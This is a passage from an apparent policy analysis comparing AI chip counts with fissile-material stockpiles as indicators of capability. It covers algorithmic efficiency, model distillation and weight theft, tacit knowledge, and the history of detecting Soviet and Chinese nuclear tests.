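Under extreme scale dependence, a tenfold better algorithm gives no benefit with 10 units of compute and the full tenfold benefit with 100. The true relationship is probably somewhere between the two formulas. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large amounts of compute because companies kept buying more of it. If companies stopped, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

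Scale dependence makes a chip count more useful for ruling out small developers, because a small stock of chips gains less from better algorithms than the usual estimate of threefold a year implies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would be more effective than earlier estimates suggested. Scale dependence helps less in ranking two very large developers, since both probably have enough compute to use any algorithm they know.

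"Effective compute" also depends on the choice of base year. In a mixture-of-experts Transformer, only part of the network works on each word. Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of a series of ever larger models of this kind grows about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it does not grow at all, because they treat the method's advantage as a constant factor of two. An official who reads that a rival's efficiency is rising by 63 percent a year therefore needs to know what it is being compared with.

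### When the developer with fewer chips is ahead

Developer A has 300,000 chips. Developer B has 100,000 of the same kind, but also an efficiency gain that it has not disclosed and that A lacks. Both use the same share of their chips for training, for the same length of time. Call B's gain *g*. Under the simple product, B has more effective compute when:

**100,000 × *g* > 300,000, so *g* > 3**

How large a lead that is depends on the ordinary rate of progress:

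**months of ordinary progress = 12 × ln(ratio of chips) ÷ ln(annual gain)**

| Annual gain in efficiency | To cancel twice the chips | To cancel three times the chips | To cancel ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 18 months | 28 months | 59 months |
| 3× | 8 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10× | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, B's methods would have to be more than a year ahead of A's, which is a long lead between two top companies. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate, a lead of a little under six months is enough, which is much easier to believe. The row for 60 does not really apply here, because it describes how fast followers catch up with something that already exists.

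B has to be more efficient than A, not just more efficient than the published research. A presumably has secrets too, and if its undisclosed gain is twofold, B needs a sixfold gain. An outsider who knows neither number can still say that A is more likely to be ahead, but not by how much.

Scale dependence could protect A completely. Under the extreme formula, if *T* is 3 for A and 1 for B, B's capability can never exceed 1, however good its algorithms are. A reaches 3 with algorithms of quality 1. Real algorithms are unlikely to be so extreme, but a threefold gain in a small experiment could turn out larger or smaller in a full training run, so B would be unwise to rely on it.

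### Whether chips predict algorithms

Defenders of the chip count can reasonably reply that finding and testing algorithms takes compute, so the developer with the most chips should also tend to have the best algorithms. A can run three times as many experiments as B, so B is less likely to have a secret lead in algorithms. If that is right, a threefold lead in chips would on average mean a more than threefold lead in effective compute, and the chip count would understate the gap.

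Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the proportions at Chinese companies seem to be similar. Companies would be unlikely to devote so much compute to experiments if talented researchers could do as well with a few chips.

Some ideas also fail only when a developer tries them at full size. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute may look unremarkable in a small test. Forethought argues that more compute partly substitutes for good judgment about which ideas to pursue. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could not miss it.

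The best evidence against the reply is Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. A limit of eight H100s per research team would still have allowed about half of them. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers can confirm without a full training run.

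Training the Transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. If they ran at 30 percent of peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could repeat all of the Transformer paper's training in under two seconds.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But his figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and companies' unpublished work, where compute would matter most. The computation behind a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

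Economists frame the disagreement as a question of how easily researchers and research compute can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model algorithmic progress as the joint product of the two. If they substitute easily, a developer can make up for missing chips by hiring; otherwise, a shortage of chips holds back even the best team. Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt to measure which is true as inconclusive. Tadepalli uses the number of staff as his main measure of research effort, and in his model doubling that effort can produce less than twice the progress because people duplicate one another's work.

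On this evidence, the reply is more convincing for small groups than for comparisons between large ones. A developer with 100 chips will soon struggle to test even a typical new idea. But 1,000 H100s is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and every leading company can run many experiments of that size at once. Their choice of experiments then separates them, and a chip count does not measure that.

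### How the gains differ from those in weapon design

Algorithms have probably improved faster than weapons ever did after 1945. Grace's figure of a 1,100-fold gain in explosive power for weight between 1945 and 1960 averages 1.6 times a year. That was the fastest period of weapon design, and it only matches the slowest estimates for algorithms. At threefold a year, algorithms would improve by a factor of 14 million in fifteen years. A conversion rate from chips to AI capability is therefore out of date within a year, while an old rate for converting fissile material to weapons still works for an old arsenal.

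Nobody knows of a limit on algorithmic efficiency comparable to the 17 kilotons of energy in a kilogram of fissile uranium. Some parts of training do have a limit. For example, a developer that runs its chips at half their peak speed can at most double that speed. Gundlach expects progress in the small-model competition to end eventually, but thinks several more orders of magnitude of improvement are possible first. An outsider therefore cannot calculate from a developer's chip count the most capable model it could ever train.

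Chip counts are a better guide than fissile material stockpiles in one respect. If the most important algorithms deliver their full benefit only with a great deal of compute, the largest developers gain the most from them, so algorithmic progress tends to preserve the ranking by chips. Boosting, by contrast, improves each warhead as much for a state with ten as for a state with a thousand. The nearest nuclear parallel to such algorithms is the two-stage weapon, which is useless to a state without the fissile material to set it off, but that requires only enough for one fission explosion.

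Both counts also leave out inputs other than design. For weapons, these are fusion fuel and ordinary uranium. For AI, the main one is data, which most measured rates of "algorithmic" progress implicitly include.

Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from the rest of algorithmic progress by training models with every combination of methods and datasets from seven different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents the researcher Beren Millidge's argument for the broader claim in its title.

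Gundlach is less convinced and suspects that much of the apparent gain comes from using data properly, for instance by not showing a model the same text ten times. He suspects that better data quality alone produced perhaps a two- to fourfold gain. Patel and Han themselves warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They add that the main contribution of many better methods was to make very large training runs possible, an effect their small experiments could not capture.

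Who is right makes little difference to someone counting chips, because the count includes neither data nor methods. It matters more to someone looking for other evidence, because companies that buy data leave invoices. Epoch AI reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Data also last longer than tritium, which decays.

### Small models and small warheads

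The closest counterpart of miniaturization is making a model small enough to run on fewer or weaker chips. How much memory a model needs depends mainly on its weights:

**memory = number of weights × bytes per weight**

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 chip. If its owner rounds each weight to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, the model needs 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Developers can also train a model with fewer weights from the start. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3, the company's much larger model from 2020, but does substantially better on a standard test of knowledge.

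Another route is distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained before it could be distilled.

A good small model, like a light warhead, can be expensive to develop. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model, achieved by training a smaller one for longer, takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. According to Patel and Han, some leading models train on up to a hundred times more text than would make the best use of training compute, because this makes them cheaper to run. A developer may therefore need many chips to train a model that can run on only a few.

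People who want to monitor AI training worry that training itself requires less and less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could then no longer control such models by controlling compute. Going from 10,000 H100s to one would take a little over eight years at the threefold rate, but nearly twenty at the 1.6-fold rate measured on small models, so regulators have a strong interest in knowing how much the gains depend on scale.

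The parallel with miniaturization does not extend to delivery. The US Navy needed a lighter warhead to have Polaris, but a model that fills a data center can already reach anyone with an internet connection. Its owner can use it at full size, but needs a smaller version to cut costs or to run it on a drone or laptop that may lose its connection.

Small models also benefit people who could never have trained them. Every warhead, however light, needs its own fissile material, but once one developer has trained a small model on thousands of chips, anyone who obtains the weights can run it on a single chip.

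## How designs and algorithms are copied and put to use

A thief can copy model weights but not a warhead. Nuclear and AI programs are more alike in most of the other things they copy. A program can pick up an idea, such as the news that boosting works. It can obtain full instructions in drawings or code. It can also acquire practical skill, usually by hiring people who have it.

| What the recipient gets | Nuclear program | AI program | What the recipient still needs |
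|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | News that a type of weapon works | A paper on a new training method | Instructions, skill, and material or chips |
| Full instructions | Drawings and specifications | Training code, settings and data | Skill, and material or chips |
| Practical skill | Experienced designers and machinists | Experienced researchers and engineers | Material or chips |
| A finished product | A warhead | Model weights | A means of delivery for the warhead, chips to run the weights |

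Except for a stolen warhead, which contains plutonium, everything in the table makes the recipient stronger without adding to the stock that outsiders count.

### Designing a bomb from open sources

In the spring of 1964, Livermore assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature alone. A third joined them a year later. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has collected the project's surviving records.

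The physicists completed their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. After they gave their last briefing, James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the project's report, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the result stunned civilian officials but did not surprise scientists. Even so, Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use Livermore's computers. They also knew from the start that a bomb would work, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos had not known. Two reviewers found that the three physicists' calculations disagreed with the laboratory's, which were made with computer codes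 the three lacked. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment covered only the step from public ideas to instructions.

Most of the cost of a real program would have come later. An appendix to the project's report lists plutonium production as the major expense, estimating about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants and about $10 million a year to run them.

If three clever people can design a first bomb, material is probably what holds a country back, which supports counting plutonium. The support is weaker for later bombs. The physicists wrote that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing, and thermonuclear yields are the hardest to predict from a plutonium count.

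### Tacit knowledge in weapons work

The best-known account of what blueprints leave out is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists of technology. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and pass it on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice. Written instructions do not fully convey it, so it usually passes from person to person.

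In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if people stopped designing and testing weapons, the skill could die out with the current designers, and the world would in a sense have uninvented the bomb even though the documents survived.

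Frank similarly thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about fission weapons, but that knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer. Livermore's managers were concerned enough about informal knowledge that they let the Nth Country physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite the fact that later programs were not generally faster than the first. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to test a bomb, nearly twice as long as the Manhattan Project. But Britain also had less money and had to build its own reactors, which weakens this evidence. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a new nuclear state needs, and most of the items are resources rather than knowledge: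 fissile material, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. A lack of any of these may have slowed the later programs.

### Soviet espionage and the Khan network

The instructions the Soviet Union stole for building an atomic bomb were about the best any nuclear program has had. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Fat Man design in June 1945, before it was first tested, and other spies at the laboratory supplied more. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of Fat Man.

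Even with a description of Fat Man from its spies, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb. It had to produce its own plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948. Soviet scientists also had to check what the spies had sent, learn to work plutonium metal, and make thousands of parts in their own factories. Most historians estimate that espionage saved them one to three years.

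The first Soviet bomb was nearly the same as Fat Man, so anyone in Washington who counted Soviet plutonium and assumed the bomb got about as much from it as Fat Man did would have been right. By 1951 that assumption was wrong. Soviet designers already had ideas for a better bomb in 1949, but their government preferred a design known to work. When they tested their own design two years later, it was lighter and had nearly twice the yield.

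Libya's nuclear program shows that weapon designs are of little use without material, equipment and expertise. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Around the end of 2001, the network also gave Libya documents for a nuclear weapon, reportedly an old Chinese design from the 1960s. Libya had not used them when it gave up its program in December 2003. It had only a handful of working centrifuges and nobody able to judge the drawings. It also had no weapons-grade uranium, and because capability depends on stock times conversion rate, the drawings could not make up for that.

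Investigators later found electronic files on network members' computers, including files for a smaller and more advanced weapon. Nuclear instructions like these can spread as easily as software, and nobody can be sure who else has copies.

### Papers, staff and stolen files in AI

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the popular argument that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. This compares the knowledge in one field with the material in the other, even though bomb designs are also knowledge and chips are also scarce. The commentary's stronger point is that trained models are software and that companies profit by making them widely available.

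AI ideas have mostly spread through publication. DeepSeek has published several of its methods for saving compute, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that large American developers still follow the academic literature. The same essay gives a reason to doubt that copying favours developers with fewer chips, which is that developers with more chips can copy too.

Researchers take practical skill with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, and many more have left universities for companies with a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also estimates that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Companies that can afford the most chips can usually also afford the most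 experienced people, so hiring probably reinforces the ranking by chip count more often than it changes it.

The best-documented theft of AI designs and software is by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, covering Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He told potential investors in China that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

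A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the verdict in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the theft counts but found the theft too "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" to prove that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government.

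Ding's position was a little like Libya's. A start-up with two thousand pages about Google's chips still has to get chips manufactured, which few firms in the world can do. The software would be useful sooner to a company that already had thousands of chips but could not get them to work together.

Outsiders can also learn a developer's methods through its suppliers. In March 2026 hackers used a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, to break into Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that the hackers may have obtained training methods as well as personal data.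 ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* is more cautious, because nobody outside knows how much of the leaked material was useful to a rival. At about the same time, Anthropic accidentally exposed some of its own source code, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

### How much practical skill AI training takes

Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments must be attempts at something new, but many are probably attempts to make known methods work. A company therefore probably can't train a leading model by reading the papers, studying the open models and going straight to its final run.

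Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Olmo and OpenThoughts, two projects that publish their training methods in full, have had great trouble updating those methods to learn from the strongest models. The best teacher model often turns out to be a smaller, unexpected one, which nobody could have worked out from a paper without trying it.

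Developers can acquire such skill quickly, though. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several others produced their own within months, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked. xAI, founded in 2023, matched OpenAI's best models within about two years, apparently by using around five times as much compute, although it also hired experienced people. Still, a new weapons laboratory with five times as much plutonium would have found it much harder to make up for missing experience.

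Practice is probably the main reason for the difference. An engineer who can make a hundred small mistakes in a morning learns faster than one who has to wait for a nuclear test. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. A developer with 1,000 H100s can run 125 training experiments at once on eight chips each and, if each takes an hour, pass the American total in nine hours. Small experiments do not reveal every problem, since some methods fail only at full size, and a full-size training run is as rare and expensive as a nuclear test once was.

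AI training seems to require a good deal of tacit knowledge that takes months to acquire, whereas the tacit knowledge needed for nuclear programs took years. AI developers also need chips to acquire this knowledge, which is a reason to count chips.

### Copying the finished model

The analogy between nuclear and AI programs fails most badly for model weights. Weights contain the results of all the training compute, all the data and much of the staff's skill, and anyone with access can copy them perfectly. A model keeps working after everyone who trained it has left, whereas the nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied could take their skill with them when they retired.

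Training a model takes about 6 operations per weight for each piece of text, while running the finished model takes about 2.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion pieces of text (each a word or part of one) takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about eight months at 30 percent of their peak speed. The weights fill 140 gigabytes and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes. Whoever receives them would have to process 45 trillion pieces of text with the model before using as much compute as its training took.

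Chips still matter after the theft because they limit how many copies can work at once. If a thief's 1,000 H100s achieve 10 percent of their peak speed when running this model, they produce about 700,000 pieces of text a second, enough for 14,000 copies that each write 50 a second. An owner with 100,000 of these chips could run 1.4 million copies of the same model. An outsider can therefore use a chip count much like a plutonium count, to estimate how many units a program can field, but can learn very little from it about how good each unit is.

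Model weights become public through leaks and deliberate releases. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Since then many developers have released weights on purpose. DeepSeek released those of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and other Chinese companies followed. Baidu abandoned its policy of closed models, citing DeepSeek's example as a reason. Meta, which had championed open releases, moved away from them.

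A released model raises the minimum that any owner of chips can do, so a chip count becomes a better guide to that minimum. An outsider who knows that a country has 10,000 suitable chips can assume it could run at least the best open model those chips can hold, even if it has no competent AI researchers. There is no nuclear equivalent, because governments don't make warheads publicly available.

However, someone who steals a model's weights gets only that version of the model. The owner goes on to train a better one, and the weights do not contain the code, data or experience the thief would need to do the same. The thief can still adapt the stolen model to new tasks, or use it without restriction to train another.

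### Distillation

A developer can get some of the benefit of a break-in through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As a customer of a stronger model, the developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

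| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, using computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using software tools |

In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, made a broader accusation that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Beijing called the accusations unfounded. Beijing had made a similar complaint about American companies in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The American lab Thinking Machines did use output from Moonshot's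 Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, but this was legal because Moonshot had released that model openly.

How much distillation helps is a separate matter from whether it happened. DeepSeek itself provided some of the best evidence when it distilled R1 into smaller models of several sizes. Epoch AI gives their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions:

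| Model | Weights in use at once | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematical ability, but on the science questions it scored little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer can therefore copy a narrow skill with very little compute, but needs much more to copy a broad range of abilities. Allowing for this, Epoch AI thinks distillation may reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

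The American agencies go further, inferring from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is at the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Beren Millidge disagrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026). He thinks distillation helps a model start reasoning, but doubts that Chinese labs would suffer greatly if they lost access. Lambert agrees. He says copied answers mostly help at the beginning of the refining stage, before a long process of filtering data and learning by trial and error, and they contribute less as developers put more compute into trial and error. He adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been distilled into Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models.

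The volumes of data also fit Lambert's view in DeepSeek's case, but not in every company's. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion pieces of text from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded about 1.2 billion. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion, so DeepSeek's alleged collection was less than a third of what that one experiment needed, while MiniMax's could have been 25 times as much as it needed. Lambert has said that 100 billion pieces of text could meaningfully improve a model.

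Distillation makes a rival look more efficient than its own methods are, which makes it harder to judge the rival by its chips. Anthropic uses this argument to defend export controls. It says people see Chinese models improve quickly on few chips and conclude that the controls have failed, when some of the improvement came from American models. Anthropic competes with the companies that make these Chinese models and supports the controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An efficiency gain that depends on access to someone else's model could disappear if that access ended, and the copier can't use it to surpass the model it is copying.

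### How quickly a new design reaches the whole stock

A better warhead design does not improve the warheads a country already has. The American stockpile still had no boosted weapons about three years after the first boosted test. Even refurbishing existing warheads is slow. For example, the work on the Navy's W-76 ran from 2008 to 2018.

If a country has 600 warheads and can replace 60 a year with a type that has twice the yield, the arsenal's total yield rises by 10 percent in the first year and takes ten years to double, so an estimate based on the old design becomes wrong gradually. If a software company finds a way to run its existing model with half the computation, it can install the change on all its chips in days, and an estimate of what those chips can do is then off by a factor of two.

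Improvements to training take longer to put to use because they don't help a model that is already trained. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run. In that time, the leaders gain another 32 percent in algorithmic efficiency if it improves threefold a year, or 78 percent if it improves tenfold. The developer must also first test whether the method works on its own models, and the new run needs chips that may already be in use answering users' questions.

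Some parts of copying are much faster. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. However, it still had to train on the data it collected.

Hardware can also make a copied method harder to use. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. It does use Huawei chips to run the finished model. A method that works on one company's chips may therefore be of little use on another's until engineers have rewritten the underlying software, and perhaps even after that. An outsider who adds Huawei's and Nvidia's chips together as H100-equivalents assumes that both can do the same jobs, which was not the case for V4's training.

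Software therefore spreads through a stock of chips in days or months, while warhead designs take years to spread through an arsenal. Even so, most of the improvements that produce a better model do not spread instantly.

### How long algorithmic leads last

Rivals seem to catch up with a new AI method in well under a year. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek's report on V4 says the model is three to six months behind the best models.

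Nuclear leads lasted longer than AI leads. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union with the fission bomb and three years ahead with two-stage weapons, which the Soviet Union first tested in November 1955. But algorithms improve so much faster than bombs did that a short lead in AI can be worth about as much. Between 1945 and 1960, the power of bombs for their weight rose an average of 1.6-fold a year, so a three-year lead was worth a factor of 4. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would make a six-month lead worth a factor of 3.

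These lags measure how far behind a whole model is, which depends on chips as well as methods. If the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a model three to six months behind has a quarter to half as much. A developer that got that close with a tenth of the leaders' physical compute would have to be roughly 2.5 to 5 times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could account for a gain of that size, and better methods could too. The developer might also have used more chips than outsiders think, or overrated its own model. Outsiders cannot tell from the lag alone which explanation is right.

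It is also unclear whether the lag is changing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think China's embrace of open models is closing the gap with the United States. Tang Jie has suggested that the gap may be widening, although as head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI he has more reason than most to want it to close.

### What copying does to chip ratios

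If two developers use equally efficient methods, the ratio of their chip counts is also the ratio of their effective compute. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally from a trick.

In the earlier example, developer A has 300,000 chips, developer B has 100,000, and both use the same share of them for training. Suppose A's private methods make it 6 times as efficient as public methods alone would, B's make it twice as efficient, and the two sets of methods do not overlap.

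| Who learns what | A's effective chips | B's effective chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither learns anything | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 9 to 1 |
| Both learn everything | 3,600,000 | 1,200,000 | 3 to 1 |
| Only B learns A's methods | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Only A learns B's methods | 3,600,000 | 200,000 | 18 to 1 |

The chip count is 3 to 1 in every row, but that ratio is correct in only one. It overstates A's lead if secrets leak only to B and greatly understates it if they leak only to A. Gundlach and colleagues found, when they combined several innovations, that real methods overlap, so the true differences would be smaller.

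Even when both developers learn everything, their chip counts give the right ratio between their capabilities but understate what each can do. Both can do twelve times as much with each chip as the public methods would suggest, so a regulator who had limited chips to keep everyone below some level of capability would have failed with both.

In practice methods spread after a delay. If a follower's methods stay a constant number of months behind the leader's, the error in the chip ratio settles at:

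**error = annual gain in efficiency<sup>(months of delay ÷ 12)</sup>**

| Annual gain in efficiency | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay | 12 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

Leading American companies hire each other's staff and read the same papers, so a delay of three to six months between two of them seems a reasonable guess. At the threefold rate, the chip ratio would then be wrong by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. This error is small compared with a tenfold difference in chips, but it is more than enough to reverse the order of two companies with nearly equal numbers.

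The American and Chinese cases are harder to compare because each side can copy from the other in different ways. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and release their weights, which American companies can study freely while keeping their own secret. This makes a chip ratio understate the American lead. Distillation, where it happens, has the opposite effect because it transfers abilities from American models to Chinese ones. The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either well enough to know which is larger.

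## What reveals a design advance to outsiders

Counts of fissile material or chips are misleading when one program's designs are ahead of another's, so outsiders need some sign that a design has improved. Nuclear programs have usually provided one, because states test new weapons by detonating them. An explosion shakes the ground and sends a pressure wave through the air. Unless it is contained underground, it also scatters radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders.

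### The Soviet test of 1949

*Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in 1947 General Groves and Robert Oppenheimer thought the Soviet Union was ten years from a bomb, while US Naval Intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date. By 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 barely possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

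Burr (2009), who edits declassified records for the National Security Archive, describes how the Americans detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Five days after the test, a US weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. The detection system had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. This time the Air Force sent up more flights, the Navy examined rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington, and laboratories analyzed the samples. They concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

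The forecast was wrong by nearly four years. It was corrected in less than four weeks, but the news spread more slowly through Washington. On 20 September, more than two weeks after the flight, a CIA office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. According to the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, some senior officials would not believe the news until they saw more evidence. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been off by only "a few months". That is roughly true if the error is measured from the earliest date the agency had thought possible.

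The forecast was wrong partly because the office responsible for it did not use good information that CIA agents had gathered on Soviet-controlled production of calcium for making uranium metal. The analysts also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned at Los Alamos. After the debris proved them wrong, the Air Force erred in the other direction. It estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack the northwestern United States with atomic weapons, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951. The debris showed that one bomb had worked, but the Air Force had to guess how many others there were.

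### China's uranium and its hydrogen bomb

American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as every earlier nuclear power's had. In 1963 they found a reactor at Baotou in aerial photographs, which seemed to confirm this. They also knew about a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but most experts thought its single building could not produce weapons-grade material. By August 1964, satellites had photographed a test site being prepared. In an estimate dated 26 August, reproduced in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), the agencies still judged that China would probably not test a bomb until after the end of the year, because they could not see where it would have got enough plutonium.

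China tested on 16 October, and the debris contained highly enriched uranium. The analysts had been watching the wrong material, so their count was of little use even for predicting the date of the test.

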